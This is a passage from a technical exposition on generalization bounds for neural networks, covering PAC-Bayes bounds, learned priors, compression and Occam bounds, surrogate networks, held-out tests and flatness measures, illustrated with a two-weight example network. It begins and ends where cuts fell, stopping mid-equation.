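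The proof of the PAC-Bayes bound doesn't use gradients or Hessians, and it doesn't assume that the weights are at a minimum, that the data source is realizable, or that a particular procedure produced Q. The bound therefore still holds when the loss is sharply curved or steep around the weights, though either can make it large.

For a fixed t, Alquier shows that the Q that minimizes the right-hand side is the Gibbs posterior, which weights each w by its prior probability times exp(−t·L̂(w)). The sampler that estimates the learning coefficient draws from a distribution of this kind, with t = nβ and the spring acting as a Gaussian prior. But the spring pulls towards the trained weights, so it depends on the sample and cannot serve as P in the theorem. The bound does apply when the prior does not depend on the sample, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026)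 uses Watanabe's theory to evaluate it.

### What the KL term measures

Take the prior N(0, 1) for each weight of the example network, and a Gaussian posterior of width s around the pair (a, b). The divergence is

KL = (a² + b²)/2 + (s² − 1 − ln s²).

The first part grows with the distance of the weights from the prior's centre. The second part grows as the posterior narrows, because a narrow posterior specifies the weights more precisely. At width 0.1 the second part is 3.62 nats wherever the posterior is centred. The gaps in the table come from McAllester's form of the bound with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

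| Centre of the posterior | Widths for a and b | Spread of the product ab | KL (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.07 | 3.87 | 0.074 |
| (5, 0.05) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 16.1 | 0.108 |
| (5, 0.05) | 1 and 0.01 | 0.07 | 16.6 | 0.109 |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.14 | 4.62 | 0.077 |
| (0, 0), the prior itself | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.060 |

The networks at (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.05) compute the same function, but their divergences are 3.87 and 16.1 nats. When their posteriors have equal widths, the two randomized networks behave differently, because an error in b matters ten times as much at (5, 0.05). The third row's posterior is the first row's with a multiplied by 10 and b divided by 10, so the two give every function the same probability. The KL divergence still rises from 3.87 to 16.6 nats.

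The KL term measures a distribution over weights, so it can overstate the complexity of the corresponding distribution over functions. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that the divergence between the induced distributions over functions would also give a valid bound, and is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights. We can compute this divergence for the two-weight network, where the distribution of the product ab under the first posterior diverges from its distribution under the prior by about 1.9 nats. This gives a gap of 0.067 for both the first and third rows. Nobody knows how to do this calculation for deep networks.

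The KL term also depends on the prior. If we centre the prior on (5, 0.05) instead of the origin, the divergence at that point drops from 16.1 to 3.62 nats, and at (0.5, 0.5) it rises from 3.87 to 13.8. This reverses the ranking of the two networks, although neither has changed. Wilson points out that any prior gives a valid bound, and that a prior unlike the one implicit in training only makes the bound loose. But the freedom to choose a prior is a serious limitation for a complexity measure, because its value depends on the prior as well as the posterior, and someone has to justify the prior.

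In this example the KL term is also a small part of the gap, which is already 0.060 when the posterior equals the prior. Finishing training, from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), adds 0.75 nats to the KL term and raises the gap by 0.003, while the average clipped loss falls from 0.47 to about 0.375. The upper bound on the population loss is therefore about 0.54 for the stopped network and 0.45 for the finished one, even though the stopped network is simpler by this measure.

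### What underfitting costs

A network whose training has not converged usually has a substantial training loss, which determines how fast the bound tightens with more data. For a KL divergence of 3.87 nats, as in the first row above, the next table gives the gap under the kl form at training errors of 0 and 0.3, with McAllester's form for comparison.

| Examples | kl form, training error 0 | kl form, training error 0.3 | McAllester's form |
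|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 0.00013 | 0.0075 | 0.0082 |

At zero training error, a hundredfold increase in data shrinks the gap by a factor of about 80, a rate of roughly 1/n. At a training error of 0.3, the bound remains valid, but the same increase shrinks the gap by a factor of only about 9, close to the factor of 10 that a 1/√n rate would give.

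An explicit approximation by Tolstikhin and Seldin, which Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use for their experiments, shows where the change happens:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(2·L̂(Q)·B) + 2B.

The last term shrinks like 1/n and the middle term like 1/√n. The middle term is larger when the training loss exceeds 2B, which is about 0.022 in the case with 1,000 training examples. A network that misclassifies one example in thirty therefore loses most of the benefit of the 1/n rate.

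The cause of the loss makes no difference here. In the running example, noise keeps the clipped loss at 0.37 even for the true function, so the kl form gives a gap of 0.076 at the end of training and 0.074 at (0.5, 0.5), almost the same as McAllester's bound. Stopping early prevents the fast rate only when further training would have brought the training error close to zero, as it does for image classifiers with clean labels. Large language models do not reach zero loss on their training text in any case, so the slow rate is normal for them.

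### The first useful bounds for deep networks

PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks were vacuous for a long time. Langford and Caruana computed useful bounds in the early 2000s, but for networks with only two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy later obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained fully connected networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images. After 20 passes over the data, the training error was at most 0.002. They then placed a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight, and ran another 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound, adjusting both the centre and the variances. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, which gave much better bounds than centring it on zero,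 because random initialization breaks the symmetries between interchangeable units and training seldom restores them.

The bounds on the error rate lay between 0.161 and 0.223, while the randomized networks had a test error of about 0.03. The bounds were at least five times the test error but well below the 0.5 that guessing achieves. On random labels, the same method gave a vacuous bound of 1.352. That network had learned its training labels almost perfectly but classified only about half of the test images correctly, so no informative bound could have held for it.

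The KL divergences explain much of this. For the network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, about a hundredth of a nat per weight, so the posterior barely constrained most of the weights. For a network of the same size trained on random labels, it was 201,131 nats. Growing the network to 2.4 million weights raised the divergence only to 8,558 nats. Dziugaite and Roy interpret their result as evidence that gradient descent finds solutions inside large regions where all the solutions are about equally good, which connects the bound to the older idea of flat minima.

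This experiment had already lost part of the fast rate, because randomizing the weights raised the training error from 0.001 to 0.028. With a divergence of 5,144 nats, the kl form gives the published bound of 0.161 at that training error, but would give about 0.09 at zero training error.

Dziugaite and Roy applied the method only to networks that had reached nearly zero training error, though the theorem would apply equally well to an earlier checkpoint. However, the 200,000 steps used to optimize the bound also move the weights. On a half-trained network, they would probably continue its training, since lowering the training loss lowers the bound. To certify the stopped network itself, one would have to fix the centre of the posterior and adjust only the variances.

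### Priors learned from part of the data

The largest improvements since 2017 have come from better priors. The usual method trains a network on one part of the sample, centres the prior on the trained weights, and uses the second part to compute the training loss in the bound. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the modified formula, in which the KL divergence is taken from the posterior to the learned prior and n is the size of the second part. The theorem still applies because the prior is independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound. The posterior may depend on all the data.

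This helps because the final weights are usually much closer to partly trained weights than to any point chosen in advance. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) also traces part of the looseness to the earliest examples, whose noise has an outsized effect on the bound, and shows that leaving them out of the loss estimate can turn a vacuous bound into a useful one. Guedj reports the effect of training the prior on data for networks whose units output only −1 or 1. When the prior came from 20 passes over half the data, the bound for telling low digits from high ones fell from 0.186 to 0.033. On a census dataset it fell only from 0.227 to 0.165, because the error was about 0.15 and no prior could lower the bound below that. Alquier cites a 2021 experiment with priors of this kind that gave a bound of 0.0279 on the MNIST digits, with a test error of 0.02.

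*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* shows that the prior can be computed from the entire sample, without setting data aside, if the computation is differentially private. A computation is differentially private if replacing one example hardly changes the distribution of its results. The bound then contains an additional term, which is larger when the prior depends more on single examples.

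When the prior is learned from part of the data, the KL term measures only how far the weights move while training on the rest. Suppose the first 500 of 1,000 examples bring the two-weight network to (0.4, 0.4), and the rest bring it to (0.5, 0.5). With a prior of width 0.1 around (0.4, 0.4), the divergence is 1 nat instead of 3.87. If the first 500 examples had already brought the network to (0.5, 0.5), the divergence would be 0. The final function is 0.25x in all three cases.

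In this small example, splitting the data loosens the bound. With a divergence of 1 nat and 500 examples, the gap is 0.088, compared with 0.074 for the original prior and all 1,000 examples. The divergence was small from the start, so halving the data widens the gap more than the better prior narrows it. Even with a divergence of 0, the gap is 0.082, while an ordinary test on the same 500 held-out examples would give 0.055, because it covers one fixed network and need not hold for every posterior at once. The same pattern holds at large scale, where *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as still significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

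Recent work on language models extends the idea of a learned prior by treating the whole pretrained model as prior knowledge. Madras and colleagues bound the error of an optimized prompt (the instruction given to a model), using a language model to assign prior probabilities to prompts. For a hate-speech classifier scored on at most 160 examples, the best bound was 0.468, and the test error was 0.112. That bound used a short handwritten description of the task as context for the prior. A context learned from earlier successful prompts gave a worse bound, 0.695, although the resulting prompt had a slightly lower test error.

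Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of weights fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their tasks cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and a program can check the answers. Their prior favours changes to the pretrained model that have a short description. The theorem does not restrict how the weights are found, so they first trained a large teacher model without regard to the bound, then trained a student model to copy it while changing very few numbers, in the extreme case only one. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy and exceeded the pretrained model's accuracy by 9 to 51%.

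Obtaining these guarantees reduced the student's performance to 84 to 97% of what standard fine-tuning achieves. The guarantees also don't cover pretraining, where a large language model is most likely to be underfit, because the bound measures only the complexity of the update. The pretrained model is a valid prior only if its training text did not contain the sample of prompts that the bound uses, which is hard to check for models trained on much of the web.

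### Randomized and deterministic networks

Engineers deploy one setting of the weights, but the theorem bounds the average loss over a distribution of them. We cannot shrink the posterior to a point, because its KL divergence from a continuous prior grows without limit as its width goes to zero. For a posterior at (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 8.5 nats at a width of 0.01 and 13 nats at a width of 0.001. Dziugaite and Roy state that their results concern randomized networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) adds that procedures designed to produce provable guarantees often differ greatly from standard training.

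Alquier proves a version of the theorem for a single draw. If we sample one set of weights from the posterior Q, then with high probability over both the data and the draw, its population loss satisfies a similar bound, in which the logarithm of the density ratio Q/P at those weights replaces the KL term. This bound applies to the sampled network, not the one that training produced. Dziugaite and Roy checked that their trained weights were closer to the centre of the posterior than typical samples were. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the trained network does at least as well as the samples.

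Another option is to average the network's predictions over Q. If the loss is convex in the network's output, the averaged prediction has a loss no higher than the average loss under Q. In the two-weight network, the average of ab under the posterior at (0.5, 0.5) is exactly 0.25, so the averaged predictor is the stopped network itself. Its squared-error loss is 0.0026 nats lower than the posterior's average. Clipping the loss makes it non-convex, so this argument needs data and outputs that are already bounded. In a deep network, the average output also differs from the output of the average weights, and computing it requires running many copies of the network.

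Guedj describes bounds from 2023 that replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance stays finite when Q is a single point. But the bounds do not divide it by the number of examples, so more data does not shrink it. If the loss can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, a prior concentrated at the starting weights (0.1, 0.1) gives a bound of at least 1.13 on the gap for the network at (0.5, 0.5), which is vacuous. Such bounds need priors trained on other data that already lie very near the final weights.

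*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) bounds the error of the trained network itself, not a modified version. The method divides the input space into regions and counts the training examples in each. For an image model with a validation error of 0.2, the paper reports an upper bound of 0.3, and its largest network has 600 million weights. The term added to the training error depends only on the counts, the number of regions and the confidence level, so it is the same for every network and does not measure complexity. A lookup table that stored the training images and answered wrongly on all others would have zero training error and a bound at least as low, even though its true error would be close to 100%. The bound therefore cannot hold for every network trained on the same sample, although the theorem asserts that it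 does. It would be valid for a network fixed before the sample was drawn, but it would then be a kind of test-set bound.

The most productive reply restricts the weights to a countable list of values, so that a single network has positive prior probability. The KL divergence from a point on the list is then the logarithm of 1 over that probability. Wilson uses the bound

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + √((ln(1/P(w)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

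which holds for all listed networks at once and involves no randomization. If the two weights can take only multiples of 0.1, with prior probabilities proportional to the normal density, the point (0.5, 0.5) has a probability of about 0.0012. Its cost is 6.7 nats, 2.8 more than for the randomized network, which saves by leaving the exact weights open. But the simpler proof needs no ln(2√n), and the gap comes to 0.070, slightly below the 0.074 for the randomized network. The pair (5, 0.05) is not on this list, and storing it requires a finer grid for b. In a bound of this kind, the complexity of a network is the length of its description, and the bounds built from compressed weights start from there.

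## Compression and description length

The bound for a countable list of networks has a short proof, and researchers often call it the Occam bound because it favours short descriptions. It requires the same assumptions as the PAC-Bayes theorem and a code that we fix before seeing the data. A code is a rule that turns certain bit strings into networks. No valid string may be the beginning of a longer valid string, so it is always clear where a description ends.

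### The Occam bound

If we choose a network before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its population loss exceeds its training loss by t or more to at most exp(−2nt²). Training picks a network after seeing the data, so we need a bound on this gap that holds for every network in the code at once. We therefore divide the allowed failure probability δ among the networks, giving each network with a b-bit description the share δ·2^(−b).

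These shares add up to at most δ. To see why, feed the decoder random coin flips. It receives a particular description of b bits with probability 2^(−b), and the probabilities of different outcomes cannot total more than 1. This fact is Kraft's inequality. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ·2^(−b) and solving for t gives

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all networks in the code together. This is the bound that Wilson uses, for a prior that gives a network of b bits the probability 2^(−b).

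Let each weight of the two-weight network take one of the values −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Each weight takes 2 bits to describe, so the network takes 4 bits, and with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the gap is at most 0.054. For a network chosen before seeing the data, which needs no bits, the bound would still be 0.039, so the 4 bits add only 0.015. The stopped network (0.5, 0.5) and the finished network (1, 1) are both on this grid, so each takes 4 bits. Their upper bounds on the clipped loss, about 0.52 and 0.42, differ only because their training losses differ.

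As with the PAC-Bayes bounds, the network may come from any training procedure, stopped at any time. If we choose the code after seeing results, the bound must account for that choice. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) adds log₂ K bits, rounded up, to the description length for picking the best of K settings, so choosing among a thousand settings adds only 10 bits.

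The bound also covers the exact weights that training produced, because a computer stores them with finite precision. Two 32-bit numbers take 64 bits, so the bound on the gap is 0.154 for any pair, including (5, 0.05). This stops working for large networks, because a gap of 0.1 allows only about one bit for every 35 examples. A billion 32-bit weights take 32 billion bits, so they would need about 1.1 trillion examples.

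### Compressing a network step by step

Lamb and colleagues study judges, which are language models that classify another model's output as safe or unsafe. They fine-tune existing judges, which have 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four sets of labelled examples. Their procedure is typical of compression bounds.

Lamb and colleagues first restrict what training can change. LoRA, the standard method for fine-tuning with limited compute, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small matrix product, called an adapter, that it adds to each weight matrix. Their adapter, LoRA-GT, is much smaller, with one to four trainable numbers per layer. Each number multiplies a fixed random matrix that determines how the layer's weights change.

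LoRA-GT rounds its parameters after training. At 2 bits, each parameter becomes −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. For the 32-layer judge Llama Guard 3 8B, with one parameter per layer, the rounded parameters take 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. It then runs a general-purpose compression program on the result and keeps whichever version is shorter.

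The description must also include anything else that depends on the data, such as the random seed and the chosen settings. Because descriptions differ in length, each one must begin with its length. The code used for this, by Peter Elias, adds 11 bits to an 80-bit description. The pretrained model, the rounding rule and the decompression program add no bits because they are fixed before the data arrive.

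The last step is to measure the rounded network's error on the training examples and put it into the bound. Across 60 adapters, rounding raised this error by an average of 0.065 at 2 bits and 0.004 at 4 bits, even after a search for the best scale. The shorter code still lowered the bound on average with 792 or 1,344 examples, but not with 28,984 or more, because each bit of code then adds less to the bound.

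Without the seed and settings, the description is 91 bits long, and the Occam bound gives a gap of 0.20 at 792 examples. With separate scales the gap would be 0.51. Lamb and colleagues use the slightly tighter kl form. The next table shows their results for one judge, Qwen3Guard 8B, on the smallest and largest datasets. The test errors are those of the rounded networks.

| Adapter | Egida (792 examples): bound | Egida: test error | BeaverTails (300,567 examples): bound | BeaverTails: test error |
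|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 1.000 | 0.097 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| LoRA-XS, 4 numbers per weight matrix | 0.996 | 0.143 | 0.225 | 0.168 |
| LoRA-GT, 1 number per layer | 0.360 | 0.158 | 0.169 | 0.162 |

The smallest adapter has the tightest bound on both datasets, while standard LoRA has the lowest test error and a vacuous bound. Lamb and colleagues report LoRA at the setting with the lowest test error, which slightly favors it, but the difference on BeaverTails is too large for this choice to explain. The LoRA descriptions on BeaverTails ranged from 0.8 million to 28 million bits. With 300,567 examples, even 0.8 million bits gives a bound of 0.96 on the gap between training and test error.

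### What the bits describe

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes a 2018 method by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues for proving bounds by compression. The method measures how well each layer of a trained network withstands perturbations and relates this to the length of a compressed network's description. The resulting bound covers only the compressed network, whereas the Occam bound covers any network that the code can describe. In principle that includes the trained network, though its description would be long.

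In practice, the useful bounds have also come from compressed networks. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight bounds in 2022 by confining training to a small subspace of the weights and rounding the result. In 2024 they combined the subspace with LoRA and extended the bounds to language models. Than and Phan object that these results apply to modified versions of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2, and that there is no general guarantee about how a modified network relates to the original.

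The two-weight network shows how large the difference can be. On the four-value grid, the nearest point to (5, 0.05) is (1, 0.5), which computes 0.5x instead of 0.25x. Its excess loss is 0.125, less than half of the original's 0.281. The bound at (1, 0.5) is valid, but it applies to a network that training did not produce.

For fine-tuned models, the code usually describes only the change from a pretrained model. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the change to a model with 4 billion weights consists of 3,984 numbers, 16 for each of 249 places in the model, and each number takes one of five values. The descriptions range from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for database queries. The mathematics description is 7,726 bits long, which gives a gap of about 0.077 over 456,285 problems.

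These models also choose their answers at random, so the bound has to cover randomness in both the problems and the answers. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of the input. The answer is then a fixed function of the input, so they can apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound twice, once for the problems and once for the random numbers. With 64 answers per problem, the part of the bound from the random numbers was negligible.

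Like the bounds for reinforcement learning, the judge bounds are limited to measuring the complexity of the update, not that of the whole model. Lamb and colleagues also find that the bounds depend more on the adapter's size than on the judge's, as we should expect when the judge adds no bits to the description length.

Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, encode small but complete networks. They trained language models with four layers and 4-bit weights, and evaluated the bound on 530,000 pieces of text. With ordinary compressed codes, the upper bounds on the loss were between 0.63 and 0.67 bits per predicted token. They drew the texts at random from a fixed finite collection, so the guarantee applies only to that collection, not to text in general.

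Large models need far more examples per bit. One of the 2024 papers by Lotfi and colleagues counts tokens instead of whole documents as examples. To see roughly why this matters, suppose we store a model at 16 bits per weight, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and smooth its predictions so that every token has a probability of at least one in 100 million. The loss per token is then at most 18.4 nats, which makes the gap in the Occam bound 18.4 times as large as it would be for a loss between 0 and 1.

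If tokens were independent, the gap would be about 9.7 nats at 20 tokens per weight, the usual best ratio for a fixed training budget, and about 1.0 nat at Llama 3 8B's ratio of roughly 1,900. Uniform guessing has a loss of 11.5 nats, so with enough text even uncompressed weights would give a useful bound. Such a bound would be due to the amount of text and would not be evidence that the model had learned a simple function.

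### Bounds for the network as trained

Bazinet and colleagues certify the original network through a simpler one, called a surrogate. Let f be the trained network and h the surrogate. On any input, f can be wrong only if h is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of f ≤ error of h + rate of disagreement between f and h.

The surrogate has a short description, so the Occam bound limits its error. A second bound limits how often the two networks disagree. It comes from running both on unlabeled inputs that neither saw in training and counting how often their answers differ. If they agree on 1,000 such inputs, the rate of disagreement is below 0.003 with 95% confidence. Either bound can fail, and the probability that at least one does is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.

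In the running example, (0.5, 0.5) is a perfect surrogate for (5, 0.05) because the two compute the same function. Their rate of disagreement is zero, so the bound with 4 bits and a gap of 0.054 applies to both. The original network can be arbitrarily complicated, because the calculation does not use its description.

Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of surrogate on two image datasets, the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. The table gives their upper bounds, in percent, on the error of the original networks.

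| Source of the guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Randomized surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Surrogate described by selected training examples | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| Than and Phan's bound, without a surrogate | 86.55 | 90.58 |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.50 | 5.84 |

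The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%. Disagreement with the original network added the remaining 15 points or so, which means the surrogate was a poor copy. On MNIST, disagreement added only 1 point.

Here too, the code describes only part of the surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the surrogate on 20% of the MNIST data or 50% of the CIFAR-10 data, then trained an adapter on the rest and encoded only the adapter. The encoded adapters took 0.03 to 0.04 kilobytes, or a few hundred bits. On CIFAR-10 the adapter improved the pretrained surrogate only marginally, if at all, so the guarantee there comes mostly from testing a nearly finished network on data it had not seen.

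One row of the table describes a network by training examples instead of weights. If a learning algorithm produces the same network from a small subset of the training data as from all of it, we can describe the network by listing the subset. The bound then depends on the size of the subset and the training error on the remaining examples. This works well for MNIST but badly for CIFAR-10, where the algorithm needed more examples.

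The direct bound of Than and Phan gave nearly the same result on both collections. On CIFAR-10 it was no better than the 90% error of guessing, even though Bazinet and colleagues had changed how they computed its regions to avoid vacuous values. These results are unsurprising because the bound adds the same term to every network's training error.

Disagreement between the predictions of a rounded network and its original can also be used to bound the difference in their errors, even when both networks are too large for a code short enough to be useful. Bazinet and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and a smaller language model, DistilBERT, to classify product reviews, then rounded their weights to 4 bits. Their best bounds on the difference in error between a rounded model and its original were about 2 percentage points. This answers Than and Phan's objection for a particular pair of networks, but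 it needs fresh data and does not bound the error of either network.

### Guarantees that do not depend on complexity

The best row of the surrogate table, the random subset, involves no measure of complexity at all. Bazinet and colleagues train the surrogate on one part of the data and test it on the rest, and the number of bits in the surrogate plays no role. The same is true of any test on held-out data. If we fix a network and then measure its error on m new examples, the gap is at most

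√(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

whatever the network contains. On 1,000 held-out examples and with δ = 0.05, this is 0.039 for (0.5, 0.5), for (5, 0.05) and for a network with a trillion weights.

When a training run stops early, the examples it hasn't used may serve as a held-out set. If we decide in advance to train on 500 of 1,000 examples, once each, and then stop, the other 500 bound the gap at 0.055 for a network of any size. If we use those 500 to choose among K stopping points, we add log₂ K bits to the calculation. The resulting guarantee is tight for an underfit network, but it doesn't measure the network's complexity.

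Lamb and colleagues showed this contrast by computing held-out bounds for the adapters they had compressed. Adapters with similar measured errors received similar bounds, even when their descriptions differed in length by a factor of a thousand, because the bound depends only on the measured error when the number of held-out examples is fixed.

The held-out bounds were also often tighter. Lamb and colleagues varied the held-out share of the data from 0.1% to 50%. The compression bounds were tighter when this share was small, by up to 0.27 on Egida, where labelled examples are scarce. The held-out bounds became tighter at about 10% on the two smallest datasets and at about 1% on the third smallest. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within 0.03 of each other. A compression bound is therefore mainly useful when there are too few examples to spare any for testing.

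Lamb and colleagues argue that compression bounds provide information that held-out bounds don't, because compression bounds vary systematically with description length. But description length is a term in the formula, so a longer description loosens the bound whether or not the network generalizes worse. Their experiment on choosing adapters is a better test, because it compares the adapter with the tightest compression bound against the one with the lowest error on a held-out 10% of the data.

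The two rules performed about equally well, with average test errors of 0.217 and 0.209. On Egida, the compression bound selected a short adapter with a bound of 0.394 and a test error of 0.204, while the held-out data selected a longer one with a looser bound of 0.568 but a lower test error of 0.168. The difference in test error is about seven mistakes on 196 test examples, which is weak evidence that the longer adapter is better.

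### Why a code length is only a ceiling

Even when a bound depends on description length, that length is only an upper limit on the network's complexity. We would like to know the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the network. Wilson notes that we cannot compute it, and uses the size of the stored file as an upper limit. If a network compresses to 1,000 bits, its complexity relative to the decoder used is at most about 1,000 bits. If our method fails to compress it, its complexity could still be low.

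Different codes can give very different description lengths for the same weights. When Zhu and colleagues stored each number in a fine-tuning update with a fixed 3 bits, each of the four updates took 12,036 bits. A code that gives frequent values shorter strings cut this to 3,426 bits for the programming update and 7,726 for the mathematics update, so two updates that were equally complex under the fixed code now differed by more than a factor of two. Lamb and colleagues shortened adapter descriptions by 5 to 17% just by replacing one standard compression program with another.

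The description length also depends on which of several equivalent networks we encode. With 8 bits per weight, a code can list every multiple of 0.05 between −5 and 5, and the pair (5, 0.05) then takes 16 bits and has a gap of 0.084. The pair (0.5, 0.5) computes the same function, 0.25x, but takes only 4 bits on the coarse grid, so 16 bits overestimates the function's complexity.

The 4 bits are also an overestimate. The pair (−0.5, −0.5) is on the coarse grid too and also computes 0.25x, so 2 of the 16 pairs give this function. If we only need to specify the function, we can add their probabilities to get 2/16, which takes 3 bits. The proof of the Occam bound works for functions as well as weights, and the gap falls from 0.054 to 0.050. The function 0.5x takes only 2 bits, because four pairs compute it.

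Eamaz and Soltanalian apply this idea to quantized networks. In a small example, they run all 512 possible 3-by-3 matrices with entries −1 and 1 at two levels of precision for the intermediate results. This gives 1,024 implementations, so specifying one takes 10 bits. Three of them make the same predictions on all 125 possible inputs, so specifying their shared behaviour takes log₂(1,024/3), or about 8.415 bits.

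In real networks, the savings can be large. Eamaz and Soltanalian rounded each weight in GPT-2's final layer to its sign and proved that 50,623 of these signs can be flipped in any combination without changing any prediction on 23,735 pieces of text. A code that stores every sign therefore uses 50,623 bits on information that doesn't affect those predictions. In their four-layer language models, pooling saved between 1,441 and 3,206 bits and lowered the bounds to between 0.60 and 0.66 bits per token.

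Nobody can list all the implementations of a large network, so Eamaz and Soltanalian prove that some set of them is equivalent and count only those. Leaving out other equivalent implementations can only overestimate the description length, so the result is still a valid upper bound, and it is lower than the code length. The bound also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Eamaz and Soltanalian treat implementations as equivalent if their loss is the same on every input in a stated collection, but two such networks may still behave differently on other inputs.

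The gap between the ceiling and the true complexity may be especially wide early in training, when a network's weights are still mostly their random starting values. Compression programs can hardly shorten random numbers, but a short program can regenerate them all from a random seed, and Lamb and colleagues use this to exclude their fixed random matrices from the description. Compressing the weight file to measure complexity counts the random start as if the network had learned it. A code that records only the changes from the starting weights avoids this.

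## Flatness and sharpness

A network is flat if its loss hardly rises when its weights change a little, and sharp if it rises a lot. Rounding the weights shortens the network's description, but the result is useful only if the small errors this introduces do little harm. Researchers have used flatness as a complexity measure since the 1990s, nearly always measuring it at a minimum of the training loss.

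### Four measures of sharpness

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction, and the trace is the sum of the curvatures along all the eigenvectors. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss from any change to the weights of length at most ρ. Average sharpness is the mean rise in loss when we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight. If the loss is nearly quadratic around a minimum, worst-case sharpness is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue, and average sharpness is about s²/2 times the trace.

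For the two-weight network, the Hessian of the population loss has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the other two places. At (0.5, 0.5) it is

[[0.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.25]],

with eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. The loss curves upward if one weight rises while the other falls, and downward if both change together.

| Measure | (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 0.05) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.75 | 25.0 | 2 |
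| Smallest eigenvalue | −0.25 | −0.0075 | 0 |
| Trace | 0.5 | 25.0 | 2 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Average rise, s = 0.1 | 0.0026 | 0.125 | 0.010 |

### The argument from precision

The case for flatness began as an argument about description length. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber pointed out that many weights can be specified less precisely at a flat minimum than at a sharp one, so the network can be described in fewer bits. They expected networks with shorter descriptions to overfit less. Their journal paper, *Flat Minima* (1997), supports this with a Bayesian argument.

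To count the bits needed to specify the weights, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber draw the largest box around them in which the training error stays below a tolerance everywhere. If the box extends a distance Δ on either side of a weight, that weight takes −log Δ bits, and the total is the sum over all the weights. They call any weights with an error below the tolerance an "acceptable minimum", whether or not the gradient is zero there. They call an error above the tolerance "underfitting", and a network with such an error has no box.

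The stopped network has a mean squared error of 1.56, of which 1 is noise, so it would qualify if we raised the tolerance to 1.6. A square box could then extend only 0.025 from (0.5, 0.5), but 0.33 from (1, 1). The stopped network seems to need far more precision, but only because its error is already close to the tolerance.

The algorithm that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber ran avoids this problem because it limits the change in the network's outputs instead of the change in the error. Suppose the output of the two-weight network may change by 0.05 for a typical input, and each weight may cause half of that change. Then a may vary by 0.025/|b| and b by 0.025/|a|. At (0.5, 0.5) both weights may vary by 0.05, while at (5, 0.05) a may vary by 0.5 and b by 0.005. Specifying the weights takes 8.6 bits in both cases, and 10.6 bits at (1, 1). This count can be computed before training reaches a minimum.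 It is the same for both versions of 0.25x and 2 bits higher for the finished function.

The two versions agree because each layer has one weight. In a network with one output, 1,000 weights in the first layer and 10 in the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves the function unchanged. But it removes one bit from each of the 1,000 weights and adds one to each of the 10, so the total falls by 990 bits.

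Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested their algorithm on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error rate on new points is 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks exceeded this limit by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, while ten with the same starting weights, trained to be flat, exceeded it by at most 0.25. This is good evidence that the method prevents overfitting on a small problem, but the comparison did not include underfit networks.

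### What a slope changes

If we move the weights from w to w + u, the loss becomes approximately

L(w + u) ≈ L(w) + g·u + ½·uᵀHu,

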